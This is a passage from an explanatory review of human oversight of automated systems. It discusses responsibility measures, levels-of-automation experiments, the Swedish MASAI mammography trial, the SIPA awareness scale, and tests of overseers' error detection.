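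These percentages cannot be used directly in the model, because a diagnosis has many possible answers and "twice as accurate" does not mean "twice as sensitive". But the gap in the students' task was much smaller (87 versus 69 percent of defects caught), and there the weaker judge should have contributed only 12 percent.

A rough calculation shows how much a doctor could still add on the difficult cases, where the system is right 83 percent of the time and the doctor 36 percent. If they make their mistakes independently, only the system is right in 53 percent of these cases (0.83 × 0.64), and only the doctor is right in 6 percent (0.17 × 0.36). When exactly one of them is right, it is the system about nine times out of ten. A doctor who always insisted on her own answer would lower accuracy from 83 to 36 percent. If she could somehow recognise the 6 percent and overrule the system only then,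 the pair would reach 89 percent. The real gain is probably smaller, since cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other.

To capture any of that 6 percent, she has to know when to disagree. It helps to have good grounds, such as facts the system lacks, but the test gave her few. She and the system both depended on the Gatekeeper, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is frightened or walks with a limp. The test also compared the system with generalists, but 박 notes that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. A hospital study is to follow.

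These results make it hard to defend having a generalist read the same file as the system and give the final diagnosis on her own judgment. They don't show that doctors have nothing to add. The generalist would probably contribute more by examining the patient and reporting information the system had no access to.

### An average of zero and a ruined tank of milk

The measure averages over many cases, while people usually ask about responsibility after one case has gone wrong. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) shows how much responsibility in a single case can differ from the average, using an example from an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty.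 If the operator presses the button then, the milk is ruined.

The operator can climb up and look inside, but this delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels on average. A wrongly flushed tank costs 5,040 shekels. Checking is worth the cost only if the chance of a false alert is above about 13 percent, and 99.975 percent of alerts are true. The operators estimated that, nine times out of ten, they could tell from memory whether a tank was full. Even when an operator with that accuracy believes the tank is full, the chance that the alert is false is only about 0.2 percent. The cheapest policy is to obey every alert, and an operator who follows it has a share of zero in the outcome.

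Douer and colleagues then asked five employees about an operator who obeyed a false alert and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk. The control room operator among them rated the man's responsibility for the loss as low. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker all held him largely or fully responsible, even though he had followed the policy that was right according to the calculation. The researchers acknowledge that the views of five people at one factory are anecdotal.

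The four may not have been simply wrong. In this scenario the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier and was away from the control room, and a full tank usually lasts four hours. Anyone who knew when the tank was filled would have put the chance of a false alert far above 13 percent. The figure of nine in ten averages over tanks an operator remembers well and tanks he has forgotten, so it doesn't show the cases in which checking would have helped. Nobody had put the filling time on the operator's screen, which is also an argument against blaming him. If the factory did, he would have a reason to disagree with some alerts, and his share of the outcome would rise above zero. But the control system could also check the filling time itself, and then it would hardly need him for this.

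Other measures are better suited to a single past event. Douer and Meyer contrast theirs with one by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, which counts how many other things would have to change before a person's action changed the outcome. If that number is N, the person's responsibility is 1/(N+1). In a committee vote of five to nothing, two members would have to switch before any remaining vote was decisive, so each member scores one third. The operator who pressed the button scores 1, because the milk would have survived if he hadn't. His colleagues' answers fit this measure much better than an average of zero, but both numbers can be correct, because one describes a single event and the other is an average over many.

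The averaging also requires that the person and the machine behave the same way throughout. A recruiter who checks carefully in the morning and clicks through the list after lunch has no single share. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the measure repeatedly to see whether it stabilizes, and a firm could do this with its ordinary records by comparing her first fifty decisions of the day with her last fifty. The theoretical figures also assume that the person is rational and knows exactly how good the machine is, and that her information is uncorrelated with the machine's, apart from what both reflect about the case itself.

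The model also leaves out time, so a person who must approve each action gets the same score as one who only has to stop the wrong ones. In practice the difference matters a great deal when the person is distracted, because actions then go ahead by default unless they require her approval.

### Contributions made before the first case

A person can shape every result while following all of the machine's recommendations. Suppose the recruiter sets the cut-off at 60 in January and sends out every refusal the software recommends. The formula puts her share at zero, although a cut-off of 50 would have brought many more applicants to an interview. It takes the machine's classification as given, so it counts her influence on that classification as the machine's contribution. A cut-off that stays the same all year has no entropy, so a measure of variation between cases cannot detect it.

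This is a strong reply to the claim that a low share means a person has lost control, and Douer and Meyer's second experiment supports the reply. The students contributed so much with the cautious system because its threshold didn't suit them and they had to compensate on each item. If a student had been allowed to reset the threshold to match her own gains and losses, her theoretical share would have fallen from 73 to 12 percent, while the best sensitivity she and the system could achieve together would have risen from 1.4 to 2.3. Measured this way, she would have lost most of her responsibility by getting the system to do what she wanted.

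One way to show the earlier contribution is to run last year's applications through several cut-offs and count how many results change. If lowering the cut-off from 60 to 50 changes the result for a third of the applicants, whoever chose 60 contributed a great deal.

The person who shapes the outcome is often not the overseer. If the vendor of a hiring tool set the cut-off and the recruiter only carries out the tool's recommendations, the recruiter has contributed nothing to the outcome, either in setting the cut-off or in acting on the recommendations.

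Medical diagnosis also involves decisions of this kind. The diagnostic system MAI-DxO weighs the expected value of each test against its cost, which the benchmark measures in money. A patient may care much more about avoiding a painful biopsy than about its price, or may prefer a small risk of a missed cancer to months of further tests. A doctor who establishes these preferences before the system begins helps decide which tests the patient goes through, even if she never changes a diagnosis.

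## At which stage does automation weaken human control most?

A person who adds almost nothing to ordinary cases may still have to take over when the machine fails. How well she does this depends on what she was doing before the failure, which in turn depends on which stages of the task were automated. Experiments suggest that people's ability to take over declines most once the machine starts selecting or carrying out actions, although the evidence for an exact boundary is limited.

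### Taking over from a failed adviser

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris studied people who navigated using an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. After the program failed, people were slower to decide what to do. This was associated with low situation awareness, Endsley's term for perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. How much situation awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program worked.

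Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who plans a route has to notice the roads, compare them and remember why she rejected one. If a program proposes the route, she can agree to it without doing any of that, so she has little knowledge to work from when the program stops. Similarly, a recruiter who has only approved a ranking of forty applicants would have to read their applications before she could continue without it.

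Keeping even a small part of the action may help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots did three tasks at once in a flight simulator: tracking, monitoring, and finding and attacking targets. Only the targeting was ever automated. In one condition the computer located and identified the target and released the weapon, and in another it left the release to the pilot. Pilots did the monitoring by hand in both conditions, and full automation of the targeting left them more time for it, but they responded faster in the monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that having to act keeps people alert.

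Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people control a simulated robotic arm of the kind used in space. One aid recommended camera views, and another steered the arm along its path. As long as the aids worked, people's performance improved and their workload fell as automation moved to later stages. When the automation failed, the later stages led to severe losses. Li and colleagues therefore favoured a medium stage of automation.

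Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a person has more to do when the steering fails than when a camera recommendation fails. In a fairer comparison, everyone does the whole task by hand after the failure, however much help they had before.

### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

A 2014 meta-analysis makes this comparison across several experiments. Three of its four researchers later helped defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation improves performance while it works but makes things worse when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder.

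The researchers found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. None of the experiments compared a late stage at a low level with an early stage at a high level, a pair that would have been hard to rank.

They then ranked the results in the same way, counting only statistically significant differences. Three systems that all differed significantly in performance got ranks 1, 2 and 3. If one was better than the other two, and those two did not differ significantly, the ranks were 3, 1.5 and 1.5. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is 1 if a measure always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

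| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |

The benefit for routine work is the clearest result. Twelve of the 16 experiments found it, and only one found the opposite. The loss after a breakdown was less consistent and appeared in five of nine experiments. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

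The workload result is weaker than the meta-analysis suggests. The reported p-value is 0.056, but the test statistic, −1.28 for 12 experiments, corresponds to about 0.11. In two of the experiments, more automation made the work feel considerably harder, which can happen if supervising the machine adds tasks.

These correlations show how regularly a measure rises or falls, but not by how much. If people needed a second longer after a breakdown in one experiment and crashed in another, both experiments could score −1. Small experiments also tend to produce ties, because few of their differences reach significance, so a real loss can be scored as 0.

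Each increase in automation seemed to improve routine work but put recovery from failures at some risk. The researchers found no middle level that avoided this tradeoff, and they rejected the simple rule that medium automation is best.

Their measure of recovery also covers only cases where the automation broke down completely and people had to take over. A hiring program that misreads a noisy recording keeps producing scores that look normal, so the recruiter gets no signal to take over. The meta-analysis addresses this kind of failure only in its measure of situation awareness, which counted following wrong advice, or missing what the machine had missed, as signs of low awareness.

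### The step from analysing to choosing

The researchers claim that losses grow sharply when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. In health care, for example, one machine might alert a nurse to abnormal symptoms and another might combine the symptoms into a diagnosis. Both leave the choice of treatment to people. A third machine that recommends a treatment is helping to select the action, and an automatic infusion pump that delivers the drug goes further.

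Six of the 18 experiments varied automation across this boundary. In these six, the average correlation between automation and routine performance was 0.68, compared with 0.51 in the full set. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, compared with −0.34. The researchers suggest that people understand a situation better when they choose the action themselves, much as they remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them. If taking over by hand is a serious concern, the researchers advise keeping people involved in choosing actions and carrying them out.

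The figure of −0.90 is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. In the other seven experiments that measured recovery, the average correlation was only about −0.17. The meta-analysts also chose this boundary after seeing the results, while looking for what distinguished the experiments with the largest trade-offs. The boundary is a good hypothesis, but it needs new experiments designed to test it.

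Endsley and Kaber's earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found the loss at a slightly different stage. People recovered poorly from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions. Their situation awareness was higher when the machine had been selecting among options. This suggests that people can give up some of the choosing as long as they still carry out the actions themselves.

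On both accounts, the later stages are riskier to automate, and that seems reasonably safe to conclude. It is harder to say which stage a real product automates. A program that transcribes interviews and marks the passages about relevant experience only analyses information. A score from 0 to 100 is formally analysis too, but once the software sorts the list by score, it has nearly chosen the top eight. A firm that wants its recruiter to be able to manage without the software could show her the marked passages and let her pick names before she sees any ranking.

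### Does the pattern hold in a nuclear control room?

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of these 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and that one of those gave military staff a task outside their expertise. Among these four, routine performance improved with automation in one, worsened in one and did not change in two. The three that measured situation awareness found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no effect either.

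Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pattern may hold for simple work that a student can learn in a few hours, but they doubt that it carries over to complex work. They also think that levels of automation give designers little help. Several airlines, for instance, first gave their pilots rigid definitions of automation levels. The airlines found that the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions did not form a single hierarchy, because pilots can switch each one on separately. They then revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

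However, the four experiments are weak evidence against the pattern. One had six participants and another had three in each automation condition, and studies that small rarely find a significant difference even if a real one exists. The ranking method counts each nonsignificant result as a 0.

Jamieson and Skraaning then ran a more realistic test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant tested its pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. In each scenario a valve stayed open when it should have closed. With more automation, the crews were no worse at handling the fault, their workload did not change, and their situation awareness rose.

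Wickens and colleagues object that the experiment did not test the lumberjack effect, because the valve stuck but the computer support kept working, and working support may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To test the effect, the support itself would have had to disappear or recommend a wrong step. This is a strong objection to the experiment as a test of recovery, but the experiment is still relevant to oversight. Automation often works as designed in a situation its designers did not foresee, and somebody has to notice when this happens.

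They also doubt the measure of situation awareness, a questionnaire that asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews filled in the questionnaire at the end of each scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. So the reported rise in awareness is hard to interpret.

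Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference, and the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during the failures. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not suffered. The set-up also favoured the crews, because after the first stuck valve they had reason to expect another, and they had no second task to attend to.

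These objections are enough to reject the conclusion that the pattern has nothing to offer designers of complex systems, but they don't show that it holds in such systems. Wickens and colleagues consider that question open. Balfe and colleagues provide some evidence for the sceptics in *Impact of Automation*. In a complex control environment, they found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Workload fell even when the work was disrupted, although a disruption doesn't necessarily mean that the automation has failed.

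Experts can also lose track of a situation when they work with automation. In a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, 58 percent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation. The list can't show whether more automation makes these failures more likely, because it leaves out flights on which a crew noticed a problem and dealt with it. Answering that question would require comparing different degrees of automation.

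Nuclear crews are also licensed, work together and follow written procedures, protections that most overseers of AI systems lack. The recruiter may know her field just as well, but she usually works alone and has probably never rehearsed a failure of the scoring program. It would be risky to assume she would recover as well as the crews did.

### Moving the second radiologist

Breast screening programs have tried a different division of the work at full scale. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes, but many countries have too few breast radiologists to keep this up. The work is also monotonous. A radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, and most show no sign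 of cancer.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half the women to the usual two readings. For the other half, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

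Nobody approved these assignments individually, so the score alone determined how many radiologists looked at a woman's images. Radiologists still decided whether to recall her for further tests. They could see the score, and for scores of 8 or higher the system also marked suspicious areas on the images. The AI system therefore stayed on the analysis side of the proposed boundary for the clinical decision, and selected the action only in distributing the radiologists' time.

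| Result | With AI support | Two readings without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings in the interim analysis | about 46,000 | about 83,000 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They were the trial's main outcome because missed cancers are the expected harm of removing a radiologist. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI support no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The result narrowly met this criterion, but it does not establish that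 AI support reduces interval cancers.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening and only slightly from having fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without, a difference of about 80, while interval cancers differed by only about 11. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within the trial's follow-up. Some may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and finding them earlier would be a real gain for those women. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

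The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports the savings in work from an interim analysis with about 40,000 women in each group. An examination needed a little over one reading on average instead of the previous two, a reduction of about 44 percent. At 50 mammograms an hour, this saves one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

The same figures suggest why examinations with lower scores could do without a second reader. Radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 examinations with a score of 10. The rate for the whole AI group was 6.1 per 1,000, or about one in 160, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Reserving the second radiologist for the highest scores therefore made her far more likely to be looking at a cancer and gave her the best chance of changing the result.

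However, the trial both changed how readings were distributed in the AI group and gave its radiologists scores and marks to guide them. The marks may have produced most of the extra detections, and the redistribution may have saved the time, but the trial can't separate the two effects.

### Seeing the score before or after the images

Radiologists who can see a score while they read are exposed to automation bias in both directions. A high score might lead them to recall a healthy woman, and a low one might make them look less carefully at a small tumour. The trial's averages show little sign of either harm. In the interim analysis, the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups, and interval cancers did not increase.

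The radiologists did not simply follow the highest scores either. The AI system put 490 examinations in its top 1 percent for risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer, and did not recall the other 301. These figures don't show how often the radiologists were right to disregard the system.

Averages can also hide the bias. If the marks help radiologists find twenty more tumours but low scores lead them to miss five others, sensitivity still rises, even though the five women whose tumours were missed are worse off than they would have been without AI. Measuring the bias requires taking only the examinations the system got wrong and comparing the error rate of radiologists who saw its output with that of radiologists who did not.

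Another arrangement prevents the AI score from influencing the first judgment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result. If the score was above a set limit, the examination went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Reading by two radiologists and the AI did better than conventional reading.

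This order also makes it possible to tell whether a radiologist agreed with the AI or copied it, because each radiologist records an opinion before seeing the AI result. The score can still sway the later discussion, but the group can weigh it against two independent judgments. However, two people still have to read every examination, so this order saves none of the time that the Swedish arrangement saved.

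Comparing these two studies does not show which order is better, because they also differ in the number of readers and in what the AI result was used for. A direct test would give the same radiologists comparable images and the same AI system, vary only whether they see the result before or after their own reading, and include examinations that the system gets wrong. Without those errors, showing the result first could easily look better because the result is usually right.

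### Skill after years of assistance

The breakdown experiments measured how people coped after working with automation in a laboratory. They are poorly suited to measuring lost skill, because most participants were students who had just learned the task and had no long-practised skill to lose. Bainbridge's argument concerns a slower process, in which operators stop doing the routine work that taught them to recognise trouble.

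Breast screening has some of the features that worried her. Radiologists who read 44 percent fewer examinations get less practice, unless they use the time saved to read more women's scans. They also read fewer cases alongside a colleague, and disagreeing with a second reader is one way to learn what they have overlooked. But accurate marks on an image could teach a trainee where to look, and seeing more of the difficult cases might improve a specialist's skill. Assistance could therefore improve or weaken skill, and its effect could differ between trainees and people with twenty years of experience.

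The Swedish trial compared screening with AI to screening without it, so it measured the higher sensitivity that radiologists and the system achieved together. It didn't measure how well the same radiologists would read if the system were unavailable for a month. A screening programme could test this by having them read a set of examinations with known outcomes, without AI, before introducing the system and once a year afterwards. If their accuracy fell, the programme would know it had become dependent on the system and could plan for its failures, or schedule regular unaided reading to maintain the skill.

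### Who answers for the missed cancer?

Suppose a woman's examination gets a score of 4, the one radiologist who reads it sees nothing, and the woman finds a lump fourteen months later. Under the old rules, a second radiologist would also have read the images and might have seen the tumour, though two readers missed more than a quarter of cancers in the trial.

The trial strongly supports the policy of giving scores of 1 to 9 only one reading, because this arrangement found more cancers overall and interval cancers were probably no more common. Like the recruiter who sets a cut-off using proper figures, whoever sets this policy can be responsible for it and for the errors it predictably produces.

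The radiologist is still responsible for reading the images carefully, but she no longer has the safeguard of a colleague's opinion, and she did not decide to remove it. At 50 examinations an hour she has 72 seconds for each, which is more than the recruiter's ten but not enough to make up for a missing second reader. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on facts that detection rates don't measure: whether a careful reader could have seen the tumour, whether she could have asked for a second opinion despite the low score, and whether her employer used the saved hours to raise the quota.

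## How can a person's awareness of machine processing be measured?

Researchers measure this awareness by asking people how well they can follow what a machine is doing and by testing whether they can. The two results often differ, so a firm that wants to know whether its overseers would notice a mistake needs both.

### From the situation to the machine

Endsley's situation awareness has three levels: perceiving, understanding and predicting. The Lübeck group's information processing awareness has the same levels but covers only what an automatic system does with information.

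Someone who uses an automated insulin delivery system needs both. Suppose she has just been for a run, and her system accounts for exercise only if she reports it.

| Level | Awareness of the situation | Awareness of the machine's processing |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Her glucose is falling and she has just exercised | The system has her glucose readings and knows how much insulin is still active, but has no record of the run |
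| Understand | Exercise has made her body respond more strongly to insulin | The system is calculating doses as if she had been sitting at her desk |
| Predict | Her glucose may soon fall too low | If she reports the run, the system will deliver less insulin |

With only the first kind of awareness, she knows that her glucose is falling but may assume that the system has detected the run and is already holding back insulin. If so, she waits for a correction that may come too late.

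Schrills treats information processing awareness as a subset of situation awareness because the machine is part of the situation. People can also have situation awareness when no machine is processing anything, such as when they cross a road.

### The SIPA scale

Subjective information processing awareness (SIPA) is a person's sense that a system enables them to perceive, understand and predict its processing. The SIPA scale measures this with six items, two for each level, selected from an initial 12. Because the items describe the system rather than the person, the levels are called transparency, understandability and predictability.

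| Facet | Item | What an insulin user has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "It was transparent to me which information was collected by the system." | Whether she could tell what data the system gathers |
| Transparency | "The information that the system could acquire was observable for me." | Whether she could see those data herself |
| Understandability | "It was understandable to me how the collected information led to the result." | Whether she could follow the steps from a meal and a glucose reading to a dose |
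| Understandability | "The system's information processing was comprehensible to me." | Whether the calculation as a whole made sense to her |
| Predictability | "With the information accessible for me, the results were foreseeable for me." | Whether she could have guessed the dose from what she saw |
| Predictability | "The system's information processing was predictable for me." | Whether she could tell what the system would do with its data |

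People rate each item from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree), with no neutral option. The SIPA score is the mean of the six answers. Researchers may adapt the instructions, but not the items, to the system they are studying.

They can also calculate a separate mean for each facet, which is often worth doing. One user might answer 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2 and another 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4. Both have a SIPA score of 3.67, but the first can see the data but not predict the doses, while the second can predict the doses fairly well without seeing much of the data. A better display of the data might therefore help the second user but not the first.

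All six items are worded positively. The developers tried some reversed items but left them out to keep the scale easy to understand. As a result, someone who ticks "largely agree" all the way down without reading the items gets a high score. In one experiment with the scale, the researchers had to exclude participants who gave every item the same rating.

### How well the scale performs

In *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (2024), Schrills, Sieger and colleagues gave the scale to 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 Spotify users. The Spotify users first had the service create a radio station from a song they chose. The average score was 4.24 for the app and 3.34 for Spotify.

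The scale's reliability was .93 in the first study and .91 in the second. This figure, which has a maximum of 1, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from what the six items have in common. The values are this high partly because the two items in each pair have nearly the same meaning. They show that people answer the items consistently, which is necessary for a good scale, but people can do so and still be wrong about a system.

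People who scored higher on SIPA also tended to trust the system more, with a correlation of .53 for the contact-tracing app and .30 for Spotify. They also tended to find the contact-tracing app more useful (.35), but SIPA had no significant link to usefulness in the Spotify study. This difference seems plausible, since a listener can enjoy a playlist without knowing why its songs were chosen, while someone deciding whether to isolate after a warning has more reason to care where the warning came from.

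The evaluation also included a plain-language version, which people found no easier and completed no faster. The two versions correlated at only .52, which is low for questionnaires meant to measure the same thing. The standard version correlated more strongly (.62) with a different questionnaire, about people's experience of recommendations. Small changes in wording therefore seem to affect responses considerably. Schrills and colleagues suspect that the plain items, many of which begin with "I", lead people to rate themselves instead of the system.

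Anyone using the standard English items should take them from Schrills and Franke's 2023 article *How Do Users Experience Traceability of AI Systems?*, as the table above does, because the 2024 evaluation prints the plain-language wording for both versions. Other versions are in use, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), for example, used nine items, with reliabilities from .85 to .92. Scores from different versions should not be compared directly.

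Neither study in the evaluation tested whether changing the system would change the scores. Later work suggests that it does. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people rated a robot 3.42 on the scale when it had ordinary display eyes and 4.9 when the eyes also showed some of its processing. This result doesn't show whether people with higher scores know more about the system.

### Feeling able to predict a system

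Schrills and Franke tested this with 70 people who have type 1 diabetes. The participants watched a simulated insulin system work through 60 cases, in four blocks of 15, and filled in the SIPA scale after each block. They then predicted the system's result in 20 new cases, and the researchers measured how far each person's predictions were from the system's results.

Felt awareness before the task was almost unrelated to how well people predicted. The correlations for the three SIPA facets were between −.08 and −.17, and none was significant. A sample of 70 could miss a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one. In the same experiment, the facets correlated much more strongly with trust in the system, at .58 to .85.

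SIPA scores also fell slightly after the prediction task. The researchers had expected a rise and tested for a fall only after seeing it, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, trying to predict a system may show people how little they can foresee, and giving them the questionnaire afterward may produce more realistic answers.

*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) found a similar gap with a much simpler system. The system labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up values for individual words, so it misread negations and called "Wasn't good..." positive. Two hundred people saw 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. In a statistical model that included several other measures, SIPA had no significant link to correct prediction, and higher trust in the system was linked to worse prediction.

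For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the word values. This necessarily made people's predictions less accurate, but they did not feel significantly less able to predict the system. Each of the two noise levels had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a small change in that feeling. Still, a user who does not notice that a system has become erratic has little reason to check it more closely.

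Schuff and colleagues measured this feeling with their own six-item scale and report that it does predict correctness. The evidence is thin, because the link appeared only in the model that included the other measures. One of these was SIPA, which correlates with their scale at .86. The simple correlation between their scale and correct prediction was .05. On these results, neither questionnaire can replace a prediction test.

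One likely cause is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. People often believe they understand how something works, such as a zip, until they have to explain it. An explanation on a screen can produce the same confidence, because reading it feels like understanding.

People can also underestimate how much they have learned. Schuff and colleagues cite a study of university classes in which students learned more from active exercises than from lectures but felt they had learned less, probably because the effort felt like confusion. A designer who relied only on the students' ratings would therefore have kept the less effective method.

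Felt awareness is still worth measuring, because people act on it. A recruiter who feels she understands the scores will probably stop opening the videos, whether or not she is right. Schrills considers the risk to control especially high when felt and actual awareness differ, and finding such cases requires measuring both.

### Tests with right answers

The best-known objective test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participants can't predict, hides the screens and asks them questions with known answers. For an insulin system, the questions could follow the three levels. Has the system recorded the sandwich? Why did it reduce the last dose? Will the next dose be larger or smaller?

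Pausing a task to question someone shows what they know during it, before hindsight can improve their memory of it. But this only works if the task can be stopped, and most real tasks can't. People also score better if they remember information, although knowing where to find it is often enough in practice. For example, someone overseeing an insulin pump may not remember how much insulin is active but may know exactly where to look it up.

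In a second test, the researcher changes one input and asks the person to predict what the system will do. For example, the researcher shows a case in which the system recommends five units of insulin, then adds an hour of cycling and asks what dose the system will recommend now. This is closer to what an overseer needs, since she has to recognise when a missing or false input has distorted a result.

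Testers need to choose the cases carefully, because someone who knows the right answers can predict a machine that is usually right without knowing how it works. An experienced recruiter could guess most of the hiring program's scores by judging the applicants herself. To test whether she understands the program, the firm could show her the same interview twice, once with clear sound and once with a bad microphone, and ask her to predict both scores. If she predicts the same score each time, she doesn't know about the defect that matters most. The test should also allow a realistic amount of time. People who took longer predicted better in the study of restaurant reviews, so a recruiter who does well in a quiet half hour may do much worse with ten seconds per applicant.

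The third test is to plant known errors in ordinary work, as an inspector might do to check compliance with the AI Act. Planting errors makes it possible to calculate a detection rate, which is otherwise hard because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, proposes related measures: whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, and how the AI system performs with and without oversight.

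The planted errors should look like real ones and be about as rare, because people look harder once they have found several. In hiring, if the recruiter missed a planted error, the firm would also have to correct it before rejecting the applicant.

This test measures oversight more directly than awareness, since a recruiter who reads every CV may catch a wrong score without knowing what caused it. Combining this test with a prediction test shows whether the people who understand the machine also catch its mistakes.

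### Unavailable, unnoticed or misread

A count of missed errors does not explain why overseers missed them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong until they have enough evidence to intervene. In their framework, monitoring requires that cues are available and that overseers notice them and interpret them correctly.

Suppose the recruiter rejects an applicant whose recording was full of noise. If her screen showed nothing about sound quality, the information was unavailable to her. A cue that comes too late, as in the Uber crash, is little better than no cue. More training would not have helped the recruiter or the Uber operator, because the designer has to supply the cue in time.

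If the screen did show a warning, the recruiter may not have noticed it. Perhaps it was a small grey icon next to a large red score, or one of thirty warnings that morning. A clearer display, fewer alerts or more time per applicant could help.

She may also have seen the warning and misread it. If the warning was "word error rate 35%", she might have thought that the applicant had made many mistakes in speaking, when in fact the program had transcribed about a third of the words incorrectly. In that case she needs an explanation of the figure, a clear rule for when to set the score aside, and feedback on earlier cases.

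A firm can tell these cases apart fairly easily by checking its records to see what was on the screen, stopping the task to ask the recruiter whether she saw a warning, and then asking her what the warning means. The SIPA scale is poor at detecting missing information, because a recruiter who has never heard of a cue may truthfully report that everything seemed transparent.

She might also have seen the warning, understood it and still approved the refusal. Gaube and colleagues therefore also list two conditions for intervening. The overseer must be able to act, and a suitable action must be feasible. If a daily quota kept her from opening the video, teaching her more about transcription would not change the result.

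### Errors caught and errors added

Overseers also sometimes override correct outputs, so a fair test has to count the errors they introduce as well as the ones they correct. Suppose the hiring software recommends inviting or refusing each of 1,000 applicants, and 50 of its recommendations are wrong. The recruiter corrects 30 of these but also reverses 40 recommendations that were right.

A person who catches 30 of the software's 50 errors has a detection rate of 60 percent. If she also overrides 40 of its 950 correct outputs, her false override rate is 4.2 percent. She has missed 20 errors and added 40, so 60 are left, compared with the 50 the software alone would have left.

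The table compares her with two invented colleagues, one who rarely intervenes and one who often does.

| Overseer | Machine errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50 | 95% |
| Hesitant colleague | 10 | 20 | 20% | 2.1% | 60 | 94% |
| Recruiter | 30 | 40 | 60% | 4.2% | 60 | 94% |
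| Suspicious colleague | 45 | 55 | 90% | 5.8% | 60 | 94% |

All three people are 94 percent accurate, although one misses most of the software's errors and another catches nearly all of them. Their sensitivity (d'), which combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, is about 1.2, 2.0 and 2.9. If the firm judged by accuracy alone, its best choice would be to have no overseer.

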